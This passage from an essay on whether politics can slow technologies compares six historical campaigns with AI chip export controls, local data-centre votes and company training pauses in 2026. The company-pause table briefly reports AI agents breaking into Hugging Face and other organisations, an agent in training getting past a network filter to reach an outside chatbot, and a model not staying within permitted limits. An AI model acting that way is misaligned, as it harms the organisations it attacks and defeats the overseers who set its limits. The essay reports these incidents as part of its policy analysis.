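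Two of O'Neill's admirers, Keith and Carolyn Henson, founded the L5 Society in Tucson in August 1975. They named it after a point in space where gravity would hold a colony stably, and planned to disband it at a mass meeting in a colony. The society was always small. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, puts its membership at about 3,000 in 1978 and 9,500 in 1984, while McCray thinks it never had more than about 5,000 members.

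The L5 Society's greatest victory was over a United Nations treaty on the Moon. In July 1979 a UN committee finished a draft that made the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provided for an international body to manage mining there once it became feasible. The society's members feared that this would frighten off investors and restrict settlers' freedom. They hired a Washington lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, who told them that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the treaty. By the end of November they had spent nearly $50,000 and thousands of hours, according to the society's magazine, L5 News (1980).

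Ratiner gave the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a draft letter, and that November the committee's two leading members wrote to the Secretary of State urging the United States not to sign the treaty. President Carter then ordered a task force to review it, as Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported. In July 1980 a State Department witness told senators there was no chance the United States would sign before the following year, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980). Ronald Reagan won the election that November, and no president has signed since, so the Senate never had to vote on ratification. The treaty took effect in 1984 among a handful of other states.

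L5 had much stronger allies, and one of its activists called the society "the tail on a very large dog". Mining companies objected to similar wording in the draft Law of the Sea treaty, which covered seabed minerals, and Ratiner had represented one of them, Kennecott Copper, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* reported that United Technologies, which made aircraft engines and helicopters, bought newspaper advertisements against "socializing the moon". Michaud concludes that members of Congress mainly wanted to protect seabed mining, and that the Moon Treaty's few supporters were poorly organised.

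The L5 Society did worse when it needed the government to spend money. Carter's budget of January 1980 left out $5.5 million for studies of satellites that would beam solar power to Earth, which members saw as the best commercial reason to build colonies. They recruited 500 to 700 volunteers for a "phone tree", in which each person rang others and asked them to contact Washington. They won in two congressional committees but lost in a third, which controlled the money. Michaud thinks people organise more easily against a threat than for something general and far off. L5 also needed several committees to agree to fund the studies, whereas it could defeat the treaty by persuading a president to do nothing.

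Defeating the treaty does not seem to have brought space colonies closer. The head of NASA told senators that the treaty would have little effect on his agency's programmes, and that mining the Moon was feasible but far too expensive. By the end of the 1980s, most of the money and ideas devoted to space involved lasers, according to *Premature Prophets*, Reason's review of McCray's book.

The campaigners had also lost the support of O'Neill, who had inspired them. He worried about bad publicity and was keeping his distance from the Hensons by 1976. Other supporters of spaceflight thought L5's stridency did harm. L5's leaders believed they had played an important part in saving a Jupiter probe from cancellation in 1977, but most of the congressional staff and officials Michaud interviewed thought L5's influence was marginal at best.

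### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler had worked as O'Neill's research assistant and lobbied against the Moon Treaty. In 1981 he published a paper arguing that engineers could design proteins to act as tiny machines, which could then build better machines. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines the size of a protein or smaller that would put atoms together precisely enough to make almost anything, including copies of themselves. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to promote the idea and prepare people for it. They had learned from L5's troubles and did not want another mass movement, so they held conferences, awarded prizes to scientists and raised money from software entrepreneurs.

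In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore that nanotechnology could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. McCray argues in *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005) that Drexler and his colleagues brought the subject to politicians' attention and so prepared the way for government support of more conventional research. That support came in January 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress to raise federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in a year. Lane, who had promoted the programme inside the White House, reports in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that Congress agreed to $422 million, an increase of 56 per cent, and that annual spending passed $1 billion within five years.

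Almost none of this money went to assemblers. It paid for work in chemistry, materials science and electronics at scales below about 100 nanometres, and the scientists and officials who planned the programme largely ignored Drexler. He complained that interest in these related topics had diverted resources to short-term projects, which he thought were worth doing, but not at the expense of the machines he considered most important.

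Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had lobbied for the initiative. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need several fingers to control the atoms in a chemical reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon chips. Their last published exchange, in December 2003, ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots. Yet Smalley also said that *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field.

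Some of Drexler's supporters think established scientists suppressed his ideas. The physicist Richard Jones disputes this in Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?*, a review of McCray's book. He argues that scientists compete worldwide, and that anyone who had made assemblers work would have become famous whatever Smalley thought. This is persuasive about a discovery that one laboratory could make, but less so about a project that might need hundreds of people for twenty years before producing anything, because such a project depends on the people who award grants. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what assemblers would be able to do, and recommended experiments to find out.

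Drexler's movement probably sped up conventional nanoscale research by an unknown amount, but it had no visible effect on when molecular assemblers will be built. It popularised the word "nanotechnology", and people with more influence then decided what to fund under that name. Judging by the White House accord, the same may be happening to the word "superintelligence".

### Cryonics

Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures after legal death, hoping that future doctors can revive them. The idea spread in the 1960s, mainly through a popular book by Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher from Michigan. It became front-page news in January 1967, when a group in California froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor. Cryonicists asked governments for very little. They set up their own organisations and charged members, many of whom paid through life insurance.

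Cryonics grew very slowly, and nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way. About 250 people had gone into storage by 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote after leaving MIRI to work there.

Cryonicists fell out badly with cryobiologists, the scientists who study how cold affects living cells. Muehlhauser relays one cryonicist's history of the quarrel, which he warns may be biased. In this account, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also denied sympathetic colleagues promotion within professional societies, changed the rules of their own society to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They had some reason for hostility. Freezing seriously damages tissue, and in 1979 it emerged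 that nine bodies in a vault at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, had thawed after the money to keep them cold ran out.

Muehlhauser thinks cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have failed to grow for similar reasons. Their advocates courted the general public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention the advocates received and shut them out, even though the advocates could most easily have recruited from those fields. He is very uncertain about this, because the technologies may have been too difficult. His description fits cryonics better than it fits the nanotechnology advocate Drexler, who published a technical paper five years before his popular book.

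Cryobiology has advanced. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted working kidneys into rats after storing the organs at very low temperatures for up to 100 days. Cryonicists want something much harder, but they needed this kind of research, and they might have had more influence on it if they and the cryobiologists had kept talking to each other.

### The American supersonic airliner

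In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would help build a supersonic airliner to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together. Boeing won the contract. The government agreed to pay most of the cost of two prototypes, since no company would take the risk alone.

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had military jets make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to find out whether residents would tolerate them. By the end, 27 per cent of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and supplied journalists and politicians with facts and calculations. Environmental groups formed a coalition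 against the planned supersonic airliner in 1970. Prominent economists doubted that the airliner would ever repay its public funding, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had reviewed the project for the White House, testified against it.

In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Six representatives or three senators could have reversed the result in their chamber by changing sides. The House narrowly voted to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused. By then the government had spent about $1 billion, including the cost of closing the programme.

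Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 ever flew for airlines, and the British and French governments never recovered what they had spent on developing it. From 1973 American regulators banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land, which ruled out many of the most profitable routes. Boeing's design was larger and more ambitious, and it would probably have lost money too. The campaign stopped the prototypes, but it may have had little effect on how many people flew faster than sound, because high costs and noise would have kept the number small anyway. In June 2025, after more than fifty years, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the overland ban.

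Scientists led much of this campaign. President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, partly because he was angry that advisers such as Garwin had publicly opposed his projects.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people. He postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had made joining DNA easy enough for many laboratories to do.

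In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they had assessed the dangers. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. The signers, who included some of the people best able to do this work, stopped doing it themselves. As far as anyone knows, scientists elsewhere did the same.

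About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They ended the moratorium after seven months and replaced it with precautions, which were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few were considered too dangerous to do. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of American biology, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Officials relaxed the guidelines over the following years as work continued without a known accident.

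The pause itself delayed work by seven months, and the most restricted experiments waited longer. The rules also affected how people did the work, but they do not seem to have delayed human insulin much. Genentech, founded in 1976, made it in bacteria using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines restricted less than natural human DNA. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use the natural gene and had to travel to a British military laboratory that was secure enough. Genentech and its partners succeeded first, in 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

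Scientists stayed on good terms with one another because the people accepting the restrictions had also written them. The organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and outside critics complained that biologists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium of several months on some experiments at Harvard and MIT. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to make the guidelines law for everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The restrictions also did not reach the people most likely to do deliberate harm, as the Soviet government was then expanding a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make biological weapons.

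### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Most genetically modified (GM) crops contain added genes that help them resist insects or weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. European shoppers had no strong objection at first, and British supermarkets sold about 1.8 million cans of clearly labelled GM tomato purée in three years. But in March 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Trust in food regulators fell just as the first GM soya arrived from America.

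Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and some farmers' groups campaigned against imports of genetically modified (GM) crops. They blocked ships, tore up test fields and pressured supermarkets, most of which soon removed GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, enough to stop any application from getting the 62 votes needed for a qualified majority. The European Commission could have pushed approvals through without that majority, but chose not to. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

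The EU resumed approving GM crops for import, but European farmers still grow hardly any. The German company BASF applied in 1996 to sell a potato with altered starch, got permission in 2010 and gave up two years later, moving the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina. When the EU let its members opt out of growing GM crops in 2015, 19 of the 28 asked to exclude all or part of their territory.

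In the United States, where opposition was much weaker, weedkiller-resistant varieties grew from 17 per cent of the soya area in 1997 to 94 per cent in 2014. This contrast is the best evidence in any of the six cases that a campaign can keep a profitable, working technology out of use for decades. Even so, Europeans kept importing huge quantities of GM soya for animal feed. The campaign did not stop the technology spreading in the Americas, but it had some influence there. Monsanto shelved a GM wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

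The campaign against genetically modified crops badly damaged campaigners' relations with plant scientists. Field trials of the crops in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, leaving fewer chances to study their effects on wildlife. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its opposition.

### The six cases compared

| Campaign | What campaigners did | Effect on the technology's date | Relations with scientists |
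|---|---|---|---|
| For space colonies | Spent about $50,000 by November 1979 on keeping the US out of the Moon Treaty; failed to save $5.5 million for satellite studies | None visible | O'Neill kept his distance |
| For molecular nanotechnology | Publicised a field that then got $422 million in federal money for 2001 | Probably hastened conventional research; none visible on assemblers | Leading scientists shunned Drexler |
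| For cryonics | Preserved about 250 people in 50 years | None visible | Cryobiologists shut cryonicists out |
| Against the supersonic airliner | Won votes of 215–204 and 51–46 in Congress | Ended the American programme; no successor in service 55 years later | Scientists helped to lead, and lost influence with Nixon |
| Against risky DNA experiments | Published a letter with 11 signers; held a conference of about 140 people | Seven months, longer for the riskiest work | Scientists led throughout |
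| Against GM crops in Europe | Won over governments with 30 of 87 Council votes | No approvals for five and a half years; very little planting since | Many plant scientists became hostile |

The campaigns for restraint changed the timing of technologies more than the campaigns for progress did, but politics may still be able to speed technologies up. Space colonies, assemblers and cryonics were all extremely difficult, and their supporters had little money. Even government money might not have been enough, as the disappointing AI programmes of the 1980s suggest. People who want to speed up AI today have working products and wealthy investors, so the failures of L5, Drexler and the cryonicists are weak evidence about their chances.

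### What carries over to superintelligence

Every campaign for restraint could try to block something its targets needed. Boeing needed money from Congress, biologists needed grants, and seed companies needed permits. Frontier AI companies mostly raise private money, and under current American law they need no permit to train a model. Their opponents therefore have to get a new law passed, which is much harder than blocking one. If a bill needs four independent approvals and has an even chance at each, it passes one time in sixteen. Real decisions are not independent, but the side that wants no change still has an advantage. In this respect, people who want to ban superintelligence resemble the L5 members who sought money for satellites more than those who fought the Moon Treaty. Data centres do need planning permission and electricity, which opponents can try to block locally, though a company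 can often build elsewhere.

The small number of builders is more encouraging for campaigners who want to delay superintelligence. Only three projects in the world were building supersonic airliners, and few companies are building frontier AI. The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 worked across many laboratories because biologists relied on the same few journals and funding agencies and cared about their reputations with one another. AI companies have no common funder, but they buy their chips from very few suppliers.

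Restraining a technology is harder when people expect to profit from it. The supersonic airliner needed a subsidy because nobody expected it to make enough money otherwise. Berg's letter appeared in 1974, two years before Genentech was founded, so hardly anyone had a business to lose. GM seeds were profitable, but mostly for seed companies and farmers outside Europe. A halt to frontier AI would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal, and they can spend far more on lobbying than the biologists could.

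Visibility probably also helped these movements. Anyone in Oklahoma City could hear a sonic boom, and every European bought food. The public doesn't notice training runs, and nobody can see the danger of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Accidents with weaker systems could partly make up for this, just as the infected beef scandal helped opponents of GM crops even though it had nothing to do with genes. But voters who are angry about a particular accident may be satisfied with a law against that kind of accident. The biologists did hold back for seven months from a danger that nobody could see, but they were experts persuading other experts.

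People also give up a technology more readily when they lose little by it. Without a supersonic airliner, travellers arrived a few hours later, and European shoppers could still buy cheap meat from animals fed on GM soya. But technologies are sometimes held back even when the loss is large. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Most of those people never knew that a vaccine might have saved them, so they had no reason to complain. Companies and armed forces that lost access to better AI would know what they were missing.

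Military rivalry is the biggest difference between these campaigns and one over superintelligence. None of the three campaigns asked a government to give up something it considered vital to its defence. The Pentagon did not need the airliner, and the biologists' voluntary agreement at Asilomar did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the technology for weapons. Scientists who feared that an enemy would build a weapon first have sometimes urged their own government to hurry, as Leo Szilard did with the atomic bomb. Governments that see superintelligence as a weapon will probably behave more like the Soviet Union than like the biologists at Asilomar.

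Whether scientists lead a campaign seems to affect the kind of restraint it produces. Biologists led the DNA campaign, which produced a short pause on particular experiments, followed by rules that most laboratories could accept. The campaign against GM crops, which most plant scientists did not support, produced a broad restriction that has lasted for decades. Pacing AI from within resembles the biologists' approach, while a ban on superintelligence is more like Europe's treatment of GM crops. A campaign may not need scientists to win, but without them it has fewer people who can say which experiments are dangerous and when it would be safe to start again. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have some of the standing that Berg's group had. But Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments when they published their letter, while the AI employees asked the government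 for the means to slow down later.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

All six campaigns are well known because they succeeded or failed strikingly, so they are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. Suppose 200 groups campaign against a technology and 20 succeed. If historians write about all 20 successes and only the 10 most dramatic failures, a reader will conclude that two in three campaigns succeeded, when the true figure was one in ten. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2008 about political movements in general.

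People who write about AI choose their examples for their own reasons. Muehlhauser looked for fields that resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016 and had good written histories, so he would have missed movements that nobody wrote about. Grace chose her examples to show that restraint is possible, so readers can't use them to estimate how often attempts at restraint fail.

In one of many less famous failures, American officials withheld federal money from research on in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, largely for ethical reasons. Doctors at a private clinic in Virginia went ahead without it, and the first American baby conceived this way was born in 1981, three years after the first in Britain. This fits the idea that officials can restrain a technology only by withholding something its developers need, since the doctors did not need the government's money. Frontier AI companies also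 have little need for it.

People can also easily credit a campaign with delays that would have happened anyway. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. A group that campaigned against penicillin in 1930 could have claimed nine years of success. Fuel prices may similarly account for some of what the airliner's opponents appeared to achieve.

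A fairer test would include every technology that met organised opposition in a given period, listed before anyone looked at the results, and would compare countries where opponents won with countries where they lost. The six cases can help campaigners choose their methods, but they provide very little evidence of how likely those methods are to work.

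## How far politics has changed the pace of AI so far

Governments have made decisions about AI for more than fifty years, and these are more direct evidence of how politics affects its pace than campaigns over airliners or crops. Officials made the earliest decisions to save money or catch up with another country, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

### Three decisions from the 1970s and 1980s

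In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess the AI research it was funding. In his report, published the next year, he approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but saw little future in the robots and reasoning programs meant to link the two. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively. The council cut its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities.

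The cuts mostly changed where people did the work. Geoffrey Hinton, a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the report appeared, later had trouble getting British funding and moved to California, where he continued his research on neural networks. American military funders also cut some AI projects in the mid-1970s, so the whole field may have slowed a little. In 1983 the British government changed its mind and put about £200 million into the Alvey programme for advanced computing, and companies added £150 million.

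It did so because in 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason logically, understand speech and translate languages. The project spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. Its engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted the specialised ones, and the project ended without reaching its main goals.

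The United States also responded to Japan. Between 1983 and 1993 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. The vehicle could eventually follow roads, but only at low speed, and none of the three projects came close to the original plan. DARPA moved much of the money to computer hardware in the late 1980s. The programme did support useful research, including early work on self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University.

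Political will could not speed up AI much in the 1980s because nobody had the right methods or enough computing power. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, performed at most about 1.9 × 10⁹ operations a second. It would have needed more than 150 million years to carry out 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Developers now have a method that gives better results with more computing power, so a government that paid for more chips and electricity today would probably get more for its money than Japan did. The programmes also show how one country's attempt to get ahead can lead others to spend.

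### Controls on chips

Governments can restrict AI chips more easily than the ideas behind AI. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to send the most advanced chips, and some of the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, then sold China the H800, a chip that exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to avoid the licence requirement. A year later the department restricted the H800 too, by changing its main measure from the speed of these connections to "performance density", a chip's processing power relative to its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

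The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rule. V3 was released in December 2024 and came close to the best American models. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, but because the chips had been legal to sell, V3 mostly shows that the first limit was badly chosen. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting chips, not money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei.

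Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It also estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a fifth as much would be almost a year and a half behind. The actual gap is smaller, probably because Chinese developers use published methods, learn from the outputs of American models and rent chips abroad. Export controls are only partly responsible for the shortage, since American companies also spend far more. This evidence suggests that the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years.

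On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a rule on rented chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 750 of them need about 39 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations and more than a year for one of 10²⁵. A company under the limit could therefore still run plenty of experiments, but it could not train a frontier model in a useful time. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to get round the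 limit by splitting a run between them.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that somebody will pass them on. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. It is too early to measure this, because the rule took effect on 19 November and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the effect also depends on how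 many they approve.

China can still buy some good chips, however. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies could get the H200 with a licence but had ordered few. He also said that China was probably many years behind in making its own. Bessent has an interest in calling the policy a success, and low orders may also mean that China would rather support its own chipmakers than depend on an American licence.

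Chip controls are the clearest case of a government slowing some AI developers, but they slow developers who are already behind. Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, so a chip that China cannot buy usually goes to another customer, often an American company. The controls may therefore not delay the first superintelligence, and perhaps they will bring it slightly sooner. They might still improve safety by giving the leading companies a longer lead, which those companies could use to proceed more carefully if they chose to.

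### Votes against data centres

AI companies keep their chips in data centres, and many Americans don't want one nearby. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, ranging from compulsory public hearings and size limits to complete bans (Javaid, 2026, *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*). In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters supported a ban.

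Voters in the midterms chose restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). For the whole year, the election website Ballotpedia counted 46 of 47, as reported in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). The one exception in Ballotpedia's count was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota that declined to require extra review of large industrial projects. Many news reports said that 33 of 45 restrictive measures had passed, which makes the result sound closer than it was. That figure comes from an unfinished count by the website Data Centers on the Ballot early on 4 November. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 33 measures had passed by then, six more were on course to pass, one had failed and five places had posted no results.

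The measures do less than these margins suggest. Many apply only to data centres that use more than about 25 megawatts of electricity, or only for a limited time such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A centre at that 25-megawatt limit can still train a powerful model. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the centre could run about 18,000 of them and complete 10²⁵ operations in 16 days. Frontier companies now want much larger sites, but voters set these limits with power grids and electricity bills in mind.

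The best evidence on delay comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres for the industry. Shortly before the November votes, it checked each local moratorium against the projects it might affect. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reported that the moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but had probably delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected to open across the country in 2027.

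A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site, starts before the developer has its permits, and lasts longer than anything else holding the project up. Michigan had 45 moratoriums that affected almost no planned capacity. Brownsville, Texas, had removed the land for a SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so its moratorium did not apply there. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township acted before the developer NorthPoint had applied for permission, and pushed the decision into the next year.

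Other counts make opposition look more effective. Data Center Watch, a group that follows these disputes, says opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026). That figure includes every kind of opposition and counts small and large projects equally, whereas SemiAnalysis looked at how much capacity would open late because of moratoriums. A project can also lose its site without delaying its owner much. Builders were also short of workers, gas turbines and grid capacity, according to The Week's *Data centers*. If a project is waiting two years for turbines, a one-year moratorium may not delay it at all.

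### Did construction move elsewhere?

New York's experience suggests that data centre construction could easily move elsewhere. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year. New York then had only 205 megawatts in operation, compared with 17,378 in Virginia and 7,036 in Texas, according to *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). SemiAnalysis thought the pause would delay about 0.8 gigawatts. A developer with customers across the country can usually build in another state. A journalist from *The Economist* who visited Michigan and Ohio guessed that the moratoriums had more effect on where companies built than on whether they built.

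Some construction may also leave the country. Sunnucks reported in *Data center diaspora* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data-centre plan in Malaysia the day after the election. The company must have been working on the plan for some time, so the votes can't have caused it. One consultant told Sunnucks that developers would move to friendlier states or federal land before going abroad, but that centres for training models were more likely to leave than those serving American users. Training doesn't need to happen near customers. The new chip rule covers Malaysia, but companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the licence requirement there by meeting reporting conditions.

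I would be more confident that construction simply moves if only small states had restricted it.

Texas has plans for nearly 99,000 megawatts of data centres, about ten times as much as New York. In the summer of 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centres, a pause that lawyers expected to last until mid-December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). SemiAnalysis had said it would worry about a strict statewide ban in a place like Texas that covered even centres with their own power supply. Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could delay up to 45 per cent of planned American data centres, but that is a forecast, and developers never build many of the projects they announce.

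Voters' motives also limit what these measures can do for safety. Landes (2026) pointed out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that people mainly objected to higher electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A company can meet those objections by paying for its own power station and building further from houses, and still train any AI system it chooses.

### The company pauses of 2026

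AI companies stopped more frontier training in 2026 than any law did. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers strengthen the behaviour that scores well.

| Company and month | What it stopped | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
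| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests |
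| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models; its next round of training | Six weeks for the training | Amodei's call in September for slower progress |

OpenAI restarted its largest run in August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It said it would end the September pause once it was confident in its new safeguards. Anthropic's six-week delay, counted from late November, runs into January 2027.

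Incidents explain most of these decisions better than campaigning does. No company agreed when more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of its agents attacking another company. The companies also stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong. OpenAI's September pause covered models that use tools, because such a model had evaded a filter, whereas campaigners usually ask for limits on the size of training runs. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to stop their software from breaking into other people's computers.

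The timing doesn't rule out some influence from campaigners. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared after the Hugging Face attack but before OpenAI announced its August pause. Years of argument about AI risk had also led companies to write safety policies and hire people to look for this kind of behaviour. Without those policies and staff, OpenAI might have treated the attack as an ordinary security fault. Anthropic's November pause seems to owe the most to argument, since Amodei published his second essay on pacing that month. But he was persuading his own company, and the incidents at OpenAI were among his reasons.

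### Has progress slowed?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so that people can compare models released years apart. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Between the last two models, the score rose by about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the latest figures show no slowdown.

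A slowdown would hardly be visible in the scores yet. Scores rise 14 points a year, so a two-week pause would hold them back by about half a point and a six-week delay by about 1.6 points, even if researchers did nothing useful in the meantime. Gaps between leading models are often larger than that. OpenAI also did most of the work on Astra before its summer pauses, so any effect would appear in later models.

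The index is also limited as a measure of restraint because it covers only models that outsiders can test. A company can shelve a model and still use it to help build the next one. If OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, the index would show a delay in what the public can use but miss progress inside the company. A steady trend may also hide a slowdown. Companies have been spending more and using AI to do more of their own research, which might have made progress faster still without controls and pauses. The scores can't show that missing progress, so a claim that politics has already slowed the frontier needs other evidence.

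### A game about a moratorium

Companies pause for only weeks partly because they fear their rivals, and governments have the same fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two states to work out when stopping would be in each state's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. However, readers can check the mathematics.

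Each state either races or pauses. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused.

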